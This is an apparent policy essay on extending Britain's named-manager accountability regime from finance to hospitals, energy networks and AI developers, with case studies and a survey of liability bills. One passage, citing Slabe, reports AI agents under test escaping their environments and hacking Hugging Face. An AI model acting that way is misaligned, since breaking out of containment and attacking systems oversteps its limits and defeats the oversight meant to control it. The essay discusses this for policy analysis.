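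Surveys give different estimates of how common proper governance is, largely because they ask different questions. A 2025 brief from the US health department's technology office, *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI*, reported that 71% of hospitals used predictive AI in 2024. About two-thirds of those said a committee or task force evaluated it. But when the Healthcare Financial Management Association and the research firm Eliciting Insights surveyed 233 health systems in 2025, only 18% said they had a mature governance structure and a fully formed AI strategy. Many hospitals probably have a committee that is still working out how to govern AI.

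Having a committee is also weak evidence of testing. Paige Nong and colleagues (2025) report in *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* that, in 2023 survey data, 61% of hospitals using such models had checked their accuracy with local data and 44% had checked them for bias. Hospitals with more money and technical staff were more likely to run these checks. These figures predate the Joint Commission's guidance and the spread of generative AI in hospitals, so practice may have improved.

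### How a Michigan hospital switched off a sepsis model

The University of Michigan's hospital used a model from Epic Systems, a large supplier of electronic patient records, to identify patients who might be developing sepsis. Sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection, and early treatment can save lives. The model calculated a risk score from each patient's record and alerted staff when the score was high.

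In spring 2020 the alerts became unreliable because many Covid patients had fevers and other signs that the model associated with bacterial sepsis. Samuel Finlayson and colleagues (2021), in the letter *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, report that the hospital's clinical AI governing committee took the model out of use in April 2020. The committee's chair co-wrote the letter.

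Other hospitals had the same problem. Andrew Wong and colleagues examined the model's alerts at 24 hospitals in four health systems, including Michigan's. After the pandemic began, the number of patients fell by 35% but the number of alerts rose by 43%, so nurses and doctors had more warnings to check when they had the least time. The share of patients who set off an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21%.

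Wong and another group of colleagues had also tested the model on 38,455 Michigan hospital stays from December 2018 to October 2019. They published the results in 2021 as *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Stays in which the patient developed sepsis | 2,552 |
| Stays with an alert | 6,971 |
| Sepsis cases with an alert | 843 (33%) |
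| Sepsis cases without an alert | 1,709 (67%) |
| Sepsis cases with an alert that staff had not treated in time | 183 (7%) |

Of the 6,971 patients with alerts, 843 had sepsis, so staff would have had to examine about eight patients to find one case. Epic's sepsis model scored 0.63 on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Epic's documents had reported scores between 0.76 and 0.83. Epic disputed the researchers' approach, but in 2022 it released a revised model and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it.

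The committee did well in April 2020. It had the authority to stop a commercial product and used that authority within weeks of the change, without needing to see the model's internal workings. But the pandemic exposed only part of the problem. The model had missed two-thirds of sepsis cases in 2018 and 2019, and a test on the hospital's own records could have revealed this before the pandemic. The published accounts do not measure whether patients did better or worse after the alerts stopped.

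No executive had to answer to a regulator for using the model or for how long it ran. Under a system like the SMCR, the regulator could have asked a named executive what local tests the hospital had done before launch. That might have led the hospital to test the model earlier, which would probably have helped patients more than a penalty afterwards.

### Chief AI officers in the US government

Memorandum M-25-21, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued in April 2025, requires each US federal agency to have a chief AI officer. The largest agencies must also have an AI governance board, chaired by the deputy head of the agency or someone of similar rank. The memorandum replaced one from the Biden administration that had already created both.

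M-25-21 gave agencies until April 2026 to apply minimum safeguards to "high-impact" AI, meaning uses that significantly affect people's rights, safety or access to services. Agencies must test these systems before use, assess their likely effects, monitor them, train the staff who operate them, provide human oversight and give people a way to appeal. An agency that cannot meet the requirements must stop using the system unless it has a waiver.

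The chief AI officer can grant that waiver, with written reasons. The same officer is responsible for promoting AI across the agency and so has to both encourage adoption and decide when to waive safeguards. The officer must report waivers to OMB and the agency must publish a summary, which offers some protection, but M-25-21 contains no personal penalty for a bad decision. Many agencies have also given the title to someone who was already running their technology or data, so the appointment may not bring much extra time or independence.

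The agencies' public reports mostly show how quickly their use of AI is growing. OMB's inventory for 2024 listed more than 1,700 uses, 227 of which agencies had identified as possibly affecting people's rights or safety. GAO found in July 2025 that AI uses at 11 agencies had risen from 571 to 1,110 in a year, while generative AI uses rose from 32 to 282. An inventory helps outsiders ask about a particular system, but it does not record how many harmful systems a board rejected or improved.

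An audit of the US Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs the country's largest integrated health system, shows how this arrangement can fail. The department already had a chief AI officer and a governance board in January 2026, when its inspector general warned that the health system had no formal way to identify, track and resolve risks from the generative AI chat tools its clinicians were using. The officials who approved the tools for clinical use had not coordinated with the department's patient safety centre, whose staff already had a system for investigating harm to patients.

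## The case for and against extending the finance design

As the audit of the Department of Veterans Affairs suggests, an industry could copy the posts in the finance design without copying whatever makes them work. Buckley and colleagues recommend their design to other regulated industries in a few lines and do not argue for it separately. The rest of their article suggests an argument like this:

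1. Other regulated industries face the same black box problem as finance.
2. They also have licences, supervisors and identifiable managers.
3. These features are what make named managers effective in finance.
4. The same design would therefore work in those industries.

The first premise is mostly true, because the definition covers any harm from AI that people fail to foresee or notice. A hospital or a power company can suffer such harm as easily as a bank can. But the problem may be harder to manage outside finance. Buckley and colleagues point out that finance has decades of standardised data, and they name healthcare as a field where a shortage of such data has held AI back. A hospital manager may therefore have much less data for testing a model than a head of lending has.

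The case for internal governance also depends on outside supervision being weak. In medicines and aviation, regulators examine many products before anyone can use them, so a named manager has fewer gaps in supervision to make up for.

The second premise is true of licences and supervisors, but a company's licence doesn't show that anyone has approved its managers. Zetzsche and colleagues themselves call the regimes that followed the 2008 crisis a "unique and important external framework", which is hard to reconcile with the idea that other industries already have an equivalent.

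The third premise is the weakest. The evidence that personal accountability changes conduct in finance is thin, and no published case concerns AI. The incentives also differ. In a bank, the fear of a penalty is meant to offset the attraction of profit. A manager at a public hospital usually gets no bonus for launching a model and is more likely to cut corners because of a shortage of staff or money, which a personal penalty does not fix.

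### What the design relies on

In British finance the design relies on at least five things, which other organisations have to very different degrees.

| Element | UK bank | English NHS hospital | British electricity network operator | AI developer in the UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior approval of individuals | Yes, for senior functions | No, but the hospital must check that its directors are fit | No, the licence belongs to the company | No |
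| Mapped roles | Yes | Partly, through clinical and safety posts | Partly, for cyber security | Only if the company chooses |
| Supervisor with inspection powers | Yes | Yes | Yes | None for AI safety |
| Records | Responsibilities, approvals and tests | Detailed patient records, but uneven records of AI tests | Detailed operating logs | Detailed, but mostly closed to outsiders |
| Threat of exclusion | Yes | Strong for clinicians, weaker for managers | Only under general company law | Only under general company law |

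### A hospital

Suppose an English hospital uses a model to sort chest X-rays so that radiologists read the most urgent ones first. The model puts a patient with early lung cancer near the back of the queue, and a radiologist finds the tumour six weeks late.

If the radiologist had misread the image, the hospital could owe compensation and the General Medical Council, which registers doctors, could stop the radiologist from practising. But the radiologist read it correctly. Professional liability covers the reading but probably not the order of the queue, which a manager and a supplier may have agreed between them, so a named executive would fill a real gap.

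English healthcare already has some of what the finance design requires. The Care Quality Commission (CQC) registers and inspects health providers, and it could ask hospitals for a map of who answers for which systems. This would take fairly little extra work, since hospitals already appoint clinical safety officers. Healthcare still lacks approval of individual executives and a credible threat to exclude them. The government said in July 2025 that it would create a way to bar senior NHS managers for serious misconduct, which would provide part of that threat.

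Funding is a harder problem, because an executive who answers for the X-ray queue needs to be able to pay someone to check it, and a public hospital's budget depends largely on decisions made outside the hospital. The law would also have to specify which regulator acts first when a manager is a doctor, because a medical director could face both the CQC and the General Medical Council over one decision.

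### An electricity network operator

Ofgem, Great Britain's energy regulator, licenses the companies that run the electricity networks. It can demand information from them and fine them up to 10% of their turnover. It also expects them to name a board-level person accountable for cyber security. To copy the finance design, Parliament would have to widen that role to cover automated control of the network and let Ofgem approve and ban individuals.

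The British finance regime may have most of its effect through supervisors following up with each firm's managers every few months. Ofgem could probably do this because a handful of groups own most of the networks, so its staff could get to know the managers. Other supervisors could not, because they oversee too many firms. Ian Hulme of the Information Commissioner's Office told MPs that his regulator's sector is "the whole economy", according to Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Second sitting) Debate* (2026). The office had about 550 trust service providers on its register and expected many more companies under the new law.

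The EU already threatens managers in this sector with exclusion. Under its NIS2 directive on cyber security, the boards of important organisations, including electricity companies and hospitals, must approve and oversee security measures. If an essential company ignores orders to fix a problem, authorities can seek a temporary ban on its chief executive. The directive would not cover a forecasting model that is secure but inaccurate.

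It can also be hard to separate one manager's share of a failure in electricity. Spain and Portugal lost power in April 2025 for reasons unrelated to AI. Spain's government found several causes, including the grid operator's planning and power plants that did not control voltage as required, and the companies disputed their shares of the blame. Operating logs help investigators reconstruct such an event, but investigators must still judge whose precautions were unreasonable.

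### A developer of advanced AI

A company that trains advanced AI models has managers and records but almost none of the finance design's other elements. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, identified ten gaps in British oversight of these models. The state has no statutory right to examine a model and no power to halt a release, and incident reporting is not mandatory. The UK's AI Security Institute relies on developers' cooperation to test models before release.

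Recent incidents suggest that named managers could still be useful. *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* (Slabe, 2026) recounts how, in July 2026, around 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Anthropic then reviewed its own tests and found three intrusions it had missed, from environments that staff had left unsealed because of "a misunderstanding". The reasonable-steps standard fits this kind of failure well, because an executive responsible for testing could have made sure that somebody checked that the environments were sealed, without knowing how the models worked.

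But no regulator was in a position to apply it. Slabe cites an analysis by Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena, who concluded that the new state AI laws arguably did not even require a report of the Hugging Face attack. To build the finance design around a developer, a country would need:

- a legal definition of the work that requires a licence;
- a supervisor with access to models, records and staff, including before release;
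- approval of the people in charge of training, security, internal use and release;
- a duty to record and report incidents; and
- a power to ban individuals from those posts at every licensed developer.

Even then, a national regime would have limited reach. The committee notes that most leading developers are headquartered in the United States or China. A British ban would have little effect on an executive in San Francisco who has never needed British approval.

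Fines as large as those in British finance would also be too small. Suppose a founder expects a release to add $1 billion to their wealth and sees a 10% chance of a penalty. The expected loss from a $5 million fine is then $500,000, or 0.05% of the gain. To outweigh the gain, the penalty would have to be worse for the founder than losing $10 billion. Only prison, removal from the company or the loss of shares could come close, and courts rightly require stronger proof before imposing any of these.

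A government could also abuse the power to approve executives at AI companies, for example by using it to get favours. The economist Dean Baker (2026), in *Like drunk drivers, AI CEOs should be criminally liable*, doubts that the present US administration would supervise AI well or prosecute companies in the public interest. British managers can take their cases to an independent tribunal, and a regime for developers would need a safeguard at least as strong.

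### Arguments for extending the design

The simplest argument for extending the design is that everybody would know who has to answer. A patient whose diagnosis came late would not have to work out whether the radiologist, the supplier or the IT department set the queue. The best objection is that naming an executive often settles little more than who must explain. If the executive cannot see how the supplier changed the model, the patient gets a prompt but uninformative answer. That is a better reason to give the executive more access than to name nobody.

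Supporters can also say that the law would not have to define AI. An executive responsible for the X-ray queue is responsible whether a neural network, a spreadsheet or a receptionist decides the order. But Buckley and colleagues' proposal would lose part of this advantage, because its extra duties of due diligence and explainability apply specifically to AI, so a hospital would again have to decide which of its systems count as AI. The design would keep the full advantage only if those duties applied to any system that could do serious harm.

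A duty to take reasonable steps can also outlast a particular technology. By contrast, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House of Representatives bill, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, a threshold that officials could raise by regulation but not lower. If developers learned to build equally dangerous models with less computing power, only Congress could bring those models within the law. However, a flexible duty gives managers little warning of what regulators will expect. Financial regulators provide guidance and examples, but lawyers still complain that the duty is too vague. A sector whose supervisor has no AI specialists would start with less guidance.

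Finally, a government could use the supervisors it already has. Corporate Compliance Insights describes how compliance staff become accountable for AI through oversight rules not written with AI in mind. Using existing supervisors saves the cost of a new agency, and a health inspector knows more about hospitals than a general AI regulator would. Critics reply that each supervisor would need scarce technical staff and that supervisors might reach different views of the same model. This objection looks manageable, because a shared technical team could serve several supervisors, much as the AI Security Institute already advises government. But relying on existing supervisors doesn't help with AI developers, who have no sector supervisor.

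### Arguments against

A named manager may become a scapegoat for a system they could not control. The risk is greater in a public service, where the manager often cannot raise money or refuse a national contract. One remedy is to let managers request what they need in writing and send the regulator a copy. If a hospital executive asks for two people to check the X-ray queue and the board refuses, the board would have to explain the refusal. The organisation should also remain liable, so that it cannot avoid responsibility by dismissing one person.

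A small organisation, such as a doctors' surgery with six partners, has no chief risk officer. Buckley and colleagues discuss a similar problem with financial start-ups, whose founders may know technology but not regulation. They would let the board and senior executives meet some of the requirements as a group by combining their different experience, but would still expect specific expertise from anyone individually responsible for an area. Even that may be too much to ask of the surgery. A national body could test the AI product, and the surgery could be responsible only for using it as instructed and reporting problems.

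Extending the finance design could discourage staff from reporting mistakes. This is probably the most serious objection in healthcare and aviation, which depend on those reports to prevent harm. England's Health Services Safety Investigations Body investigates without assigning blame, and the law generally protects what people tell it. A nurse who notices that an X-ray model is slow to prioritise older patients may keep quiet if the report could end the career of a manager they like, or if the manager has discouraged such reports.

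Peter Bassill, who supports personal liability for cyber security, argues the opposite. He expects a board that faces liability to want bad news early, and says security chiefs are now pressed to soften their warnings, though he has some sympathy with the worry about defensive behaviour in incident reporting. Either effect seems possible, and much depends on what the law punishes. Reports will probably become rare if managers are punished for the mistakes they reveal, but managers have a reason to encourage reports if they are punished for ignoring or suppressing them. EU aviation law protects people who report incidents, except in cases of wilful misconduct or very serious negligence, and airlines also have accountable managers, so protection for reporting can coexist with a named manager. This example is less reassuring because an airline's accountable manager faces no specific personal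 fine.

Buckley and colleagues mention the related danger that individual responsibility may make senior people monitor one another less diligently. In an operating theatre or a control room, safety depends on colleagues speaking up about work that isn't theirs.

Extending the finance design could duplicate existing duties. The maker's regulatory compliance officer, clinical safety officers at the maker and the hospital, the hospital's data protection officer and the radiologist could already have duties relating to the X-ray model. A sixth person might only add more records. It would be better to map the existing roles first and create a new one only for a decision that nobody is responsible for, such as how to order the queue.

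Naming managers at the organisations that use AI is less useful when the harm starts with the developer. A hospital executive cannot repair a flaw in a general-purpose model. If thousands of organisations use the model and each has a named manager, the same flaw would lead to thousands of investigations by people who cannot correct it. The Future of Life Institute's *Against AI Personhood and Towards AI as a Product* (2026), a summary of proposed legislation by a group that campaigns on AI risk, argues that developers control the design choices but face the least accountability.

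The best reply is to put duties on both developers and users. In September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of British MPs and peers, called for a single AI regulator and legislation covering the whole supply chain (*Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, 2026). Its recommendations would require due diligence from developers as well as users, according to Rijo's *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (2026). A hospital would still have to decide whether the model suits its patients, because the developer does not know them.

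### Proposals to make executives answerable

Politicians and campaigners made many proposals about personal liability in 2025 and 2026. Few resemble the finance design, and most would punish people after serious harm instead of naming who is responsible beforehand.

The proposal closest in form to the finance design is a British private member's bill, which Lord Holmes of Richmond reintroduced in March 2025 and Parliament has not passed. It would require businesses that develop, deploy or use AI to appoint an officer responsible for it and, according to Chambers, would add the role to company reporting under the Companies Act. The bill would extend named responsibility to the whole economy at once, including thousands of firms with no supervisor to check on the officer.

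The most direct borrowing from finance is a proposed amendment to the UK's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*. The amendment, by Baroness Morgan and Baroness Kidron, would make senior executives liable when an organisation breaks its security duties with their consent or connivance. SC Media UK's *UK peers debate personal liability for executives in cybersecurity bill* reports that supporters cited NIS2 and the rules in finance. The government preferred to fine organisations up to £17 million or 4% of annual turnover, and to require board-level governance through later regulations.

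MPs had already voted down a similar clause on boards in February 2026 (Hinks, 2026, *MPs vote against boardroom cybersecurity legislation*). Because the bill covers essential services, such an amendment would apply to electricity operators. It would not necessarily apply to AI companies, and Kidron and Lord Clement-Jones tabled a separate amendment to test whether the bill covers AI products (UK Parliament).

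British legislators have been more willing to act on a narrow harm. In April 2026 MPs backed criminal liability for technology executives whose companies fail to remove intimate images shared without consent, but rejected a proposal to criminalise the developers of harmful chatbots (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK lawmakers back liability for tech execs, scale back AI chatbots proposal*). The House of Lords had approved the chatbot offence in March, but the government wanted to extend the Online Safety Act instead (RPC, *Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots*). An executive can tell whether the company removed a given image in time, but it is much less clear what a developer must do to prevent every harmful conversation.

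American proposals go further:

- **Prison for building superintelligence.** A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders would set a sentence of up to 20 years for developers who press on with it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bernie Sanders proposes 20 year prison sentence for AI devs*.
- **Liability for hacking by agents.** Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy introduced a bill to make the developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking, reports Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*.
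- **Looking behind the company.** A bill in the Missouri House of Representatives would stop parent companies and key stakeholders from using layers of companies to avoid liability for AI they directly controlled.
- **Suing the chief executive.** Florida's civil suit of June 2026 names OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as well as the company, according to State AG Report's *AG Uthmeier Proposes Legislation to Make Tech Companies Liable*. The state alleges that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe and did not act on internal warnings.

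Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, also proposed criminal penalties for companies whose AI takes part in a crime. The Capitolist's *Uthmeier Pushes Legislation on Corporate Liability for AI-Assisted Crimes* (2026) points out that his office did not specify what knowledge or intent prosecutors would have to prove. That requirement would determine whether the law reaches careless companies or only malicious ones. Forkast contrasts this use of existing criminal law with federal bills that would create new systems, such as Senator Warner's AI AGENT Act and its "non-waivable duties of care".

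Some support comes from within the industry. In *No one is personally accountable for AI. This must change*, Giorgos Tsetis (2026), an investor with stakes in Anthropic and xAI, wants consequences for leaders who knowingly release dangerous systems, underfund their safety teams or hide problems. He would not punish every failure, and he leaves open whether the penalties should be civil or criminal. In September, several AI companies signed an accord at the White House that promised audits and board oversight of safety, but Tsetis objects that it is voluntary.

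Tsetis draws on his experience running a food supplement company, where he says personal liability made him look for risks that no checklist covered. This is one founder's account, and his product's contents stayed the same after testing. His test of knowledge would also miss executives who never asked, while the British regime can penalise them.

The European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI asks developers that sign its safety chapter to assign responsibility for severe risks to executives, risk staff and internal auditors, with oversight by the board. This is close to the three lines of defence and could become the basis for a map of responsibilities. However, signing is voluntary, and the code creates no personal penalty.

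### The main alternatives

| Approach | Who answers | Where it works best | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named manager | An executive, alongside the firm | Failures of oversight that someone could have prevented | Needs a supervisor, and does not compensate victims |
| Liability of the firm | The company | Harm with identifiable victims | Acts after the harm, which may exceed the firm's assets |
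| Product approval | The maker | Products with a fixed purpose | Slow when products change or have many uses |
| Licensing | The developer, before it can operate | A small number of very risky companies | Needs an expert and independent regulator |
| Independent audit | The developer, after an outside check | Testing a company's own safety claims | Auditors may depend on the companies they check |

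**Liability of the firm.** Under a model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), the developer of an advanced AI model would pay for all the catastrophic harm the model causes, even if the model had no defect and the developer was not careless. The developer could not argue that the model acted on its own, an excuse that Buckley and colleagues also want to deny managers. The more moderate AI LEAD Act, a federal bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Dick Durbin, would apply product liability law to AI so that consumers can sue, according to *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* from Hawley's office. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) objects that this bill and another from Hawley would set back American AI and the economy.

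Legislators could instead reduce developers' liability. A bill in Illinois would protect developers from liability for some disasters, including those that kill or seriously injure 100 or more people. Fortune (2026) reported in April that OpenAI supported the bill and Anthropic opposed it.

Slabe proposes a criminal offence for companies whose AI causes harm above a set threshold. Prosecutors would have to prove that the AI caused the harm, and the company would be guilty unless it proved that it had taken reasonable precautions. Britain abandoned a similar reversed burden of proof for senior bankers, but a presumption of guilt is easier to accept against a company, which holds the evidence and cannot go to prison. Prosecutors would also not have to find one responsible person among hundreds of staff. However, the offence gives no particular person a reason to check that a test environment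 is sealed, though a sensible company would respond by appointing someone to do it.

Under product approval, a regulator could test the X-ray model before any hospital bought it, so that each hospital didn't have to repeat the work. Approval suits a model with one purpose and a measurable result much better than a general-purpose model, whose uses nobody can fully list in advance. The regulator would also learn little about whether a particular hospital has enough staff to act on the model's results.

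**Licensing.** The campaign group ControlAI wants the AI Security Institute to become an independent regulator that licenses developers above set levels of computing power and capability. Buckley and colleagues object that AI systems change too often to be licensed. This objection is weaker against licensing a few companies, since a regulator could examine how a developer makes changes without approving each one. Licensing would also let a regulator approve a developer's executives and withdraw its licence, so a country that wanted named managers at AI developers would probably have to start with licensing.

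**Independent audit.** California, New York and Illinois already require safety frameworks and incident reports from developers of the most advanced models, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, would add federal audits. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out duties that increase with a developer's size:

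- Large developers, with at least $1 billion of AI spending over three years, would publish a safety framework and pay for a yearly audit.
- Very large developers, with at least $10 billion, would also hire a licensed verifier to assess whether their precautions are adequate.
- A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model.

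Fines would reach $1 million per violation per day, or $10 million for breaking an emergency order. Wilful breaches of an order would be criminal. The summary includes no duty to name a responsible executive.

Under the bill, a verifier could lose its licence if a model it had checked turned out to be unsafe, unless it had identified the weakness and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer did not carry out. This would give verifiers a stronger reason to put warnings in writing than members of most AI review committees have. However, the developer would still choose and pay its verifier.

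Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation defends the FRONTIER Act, arguing that verifiers can update their methods faster than Congress can rewrite technical standards. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objects that developers would still decide whether the benefits of releasing a dangerous model outweigh its risks. Another critique, *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, makes the practical complaint in its title. The office would have 180 days to write three sets of rules.

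A named executive would fit into this bill fairly easily. It could require the developer to identify who decides on each release, and require that person to answer the verifier's warnings in writing. If they approved the release anyway and the harm they were warned about occurred, investigators would know who had received the warning and what reasons they gave for going ahead.
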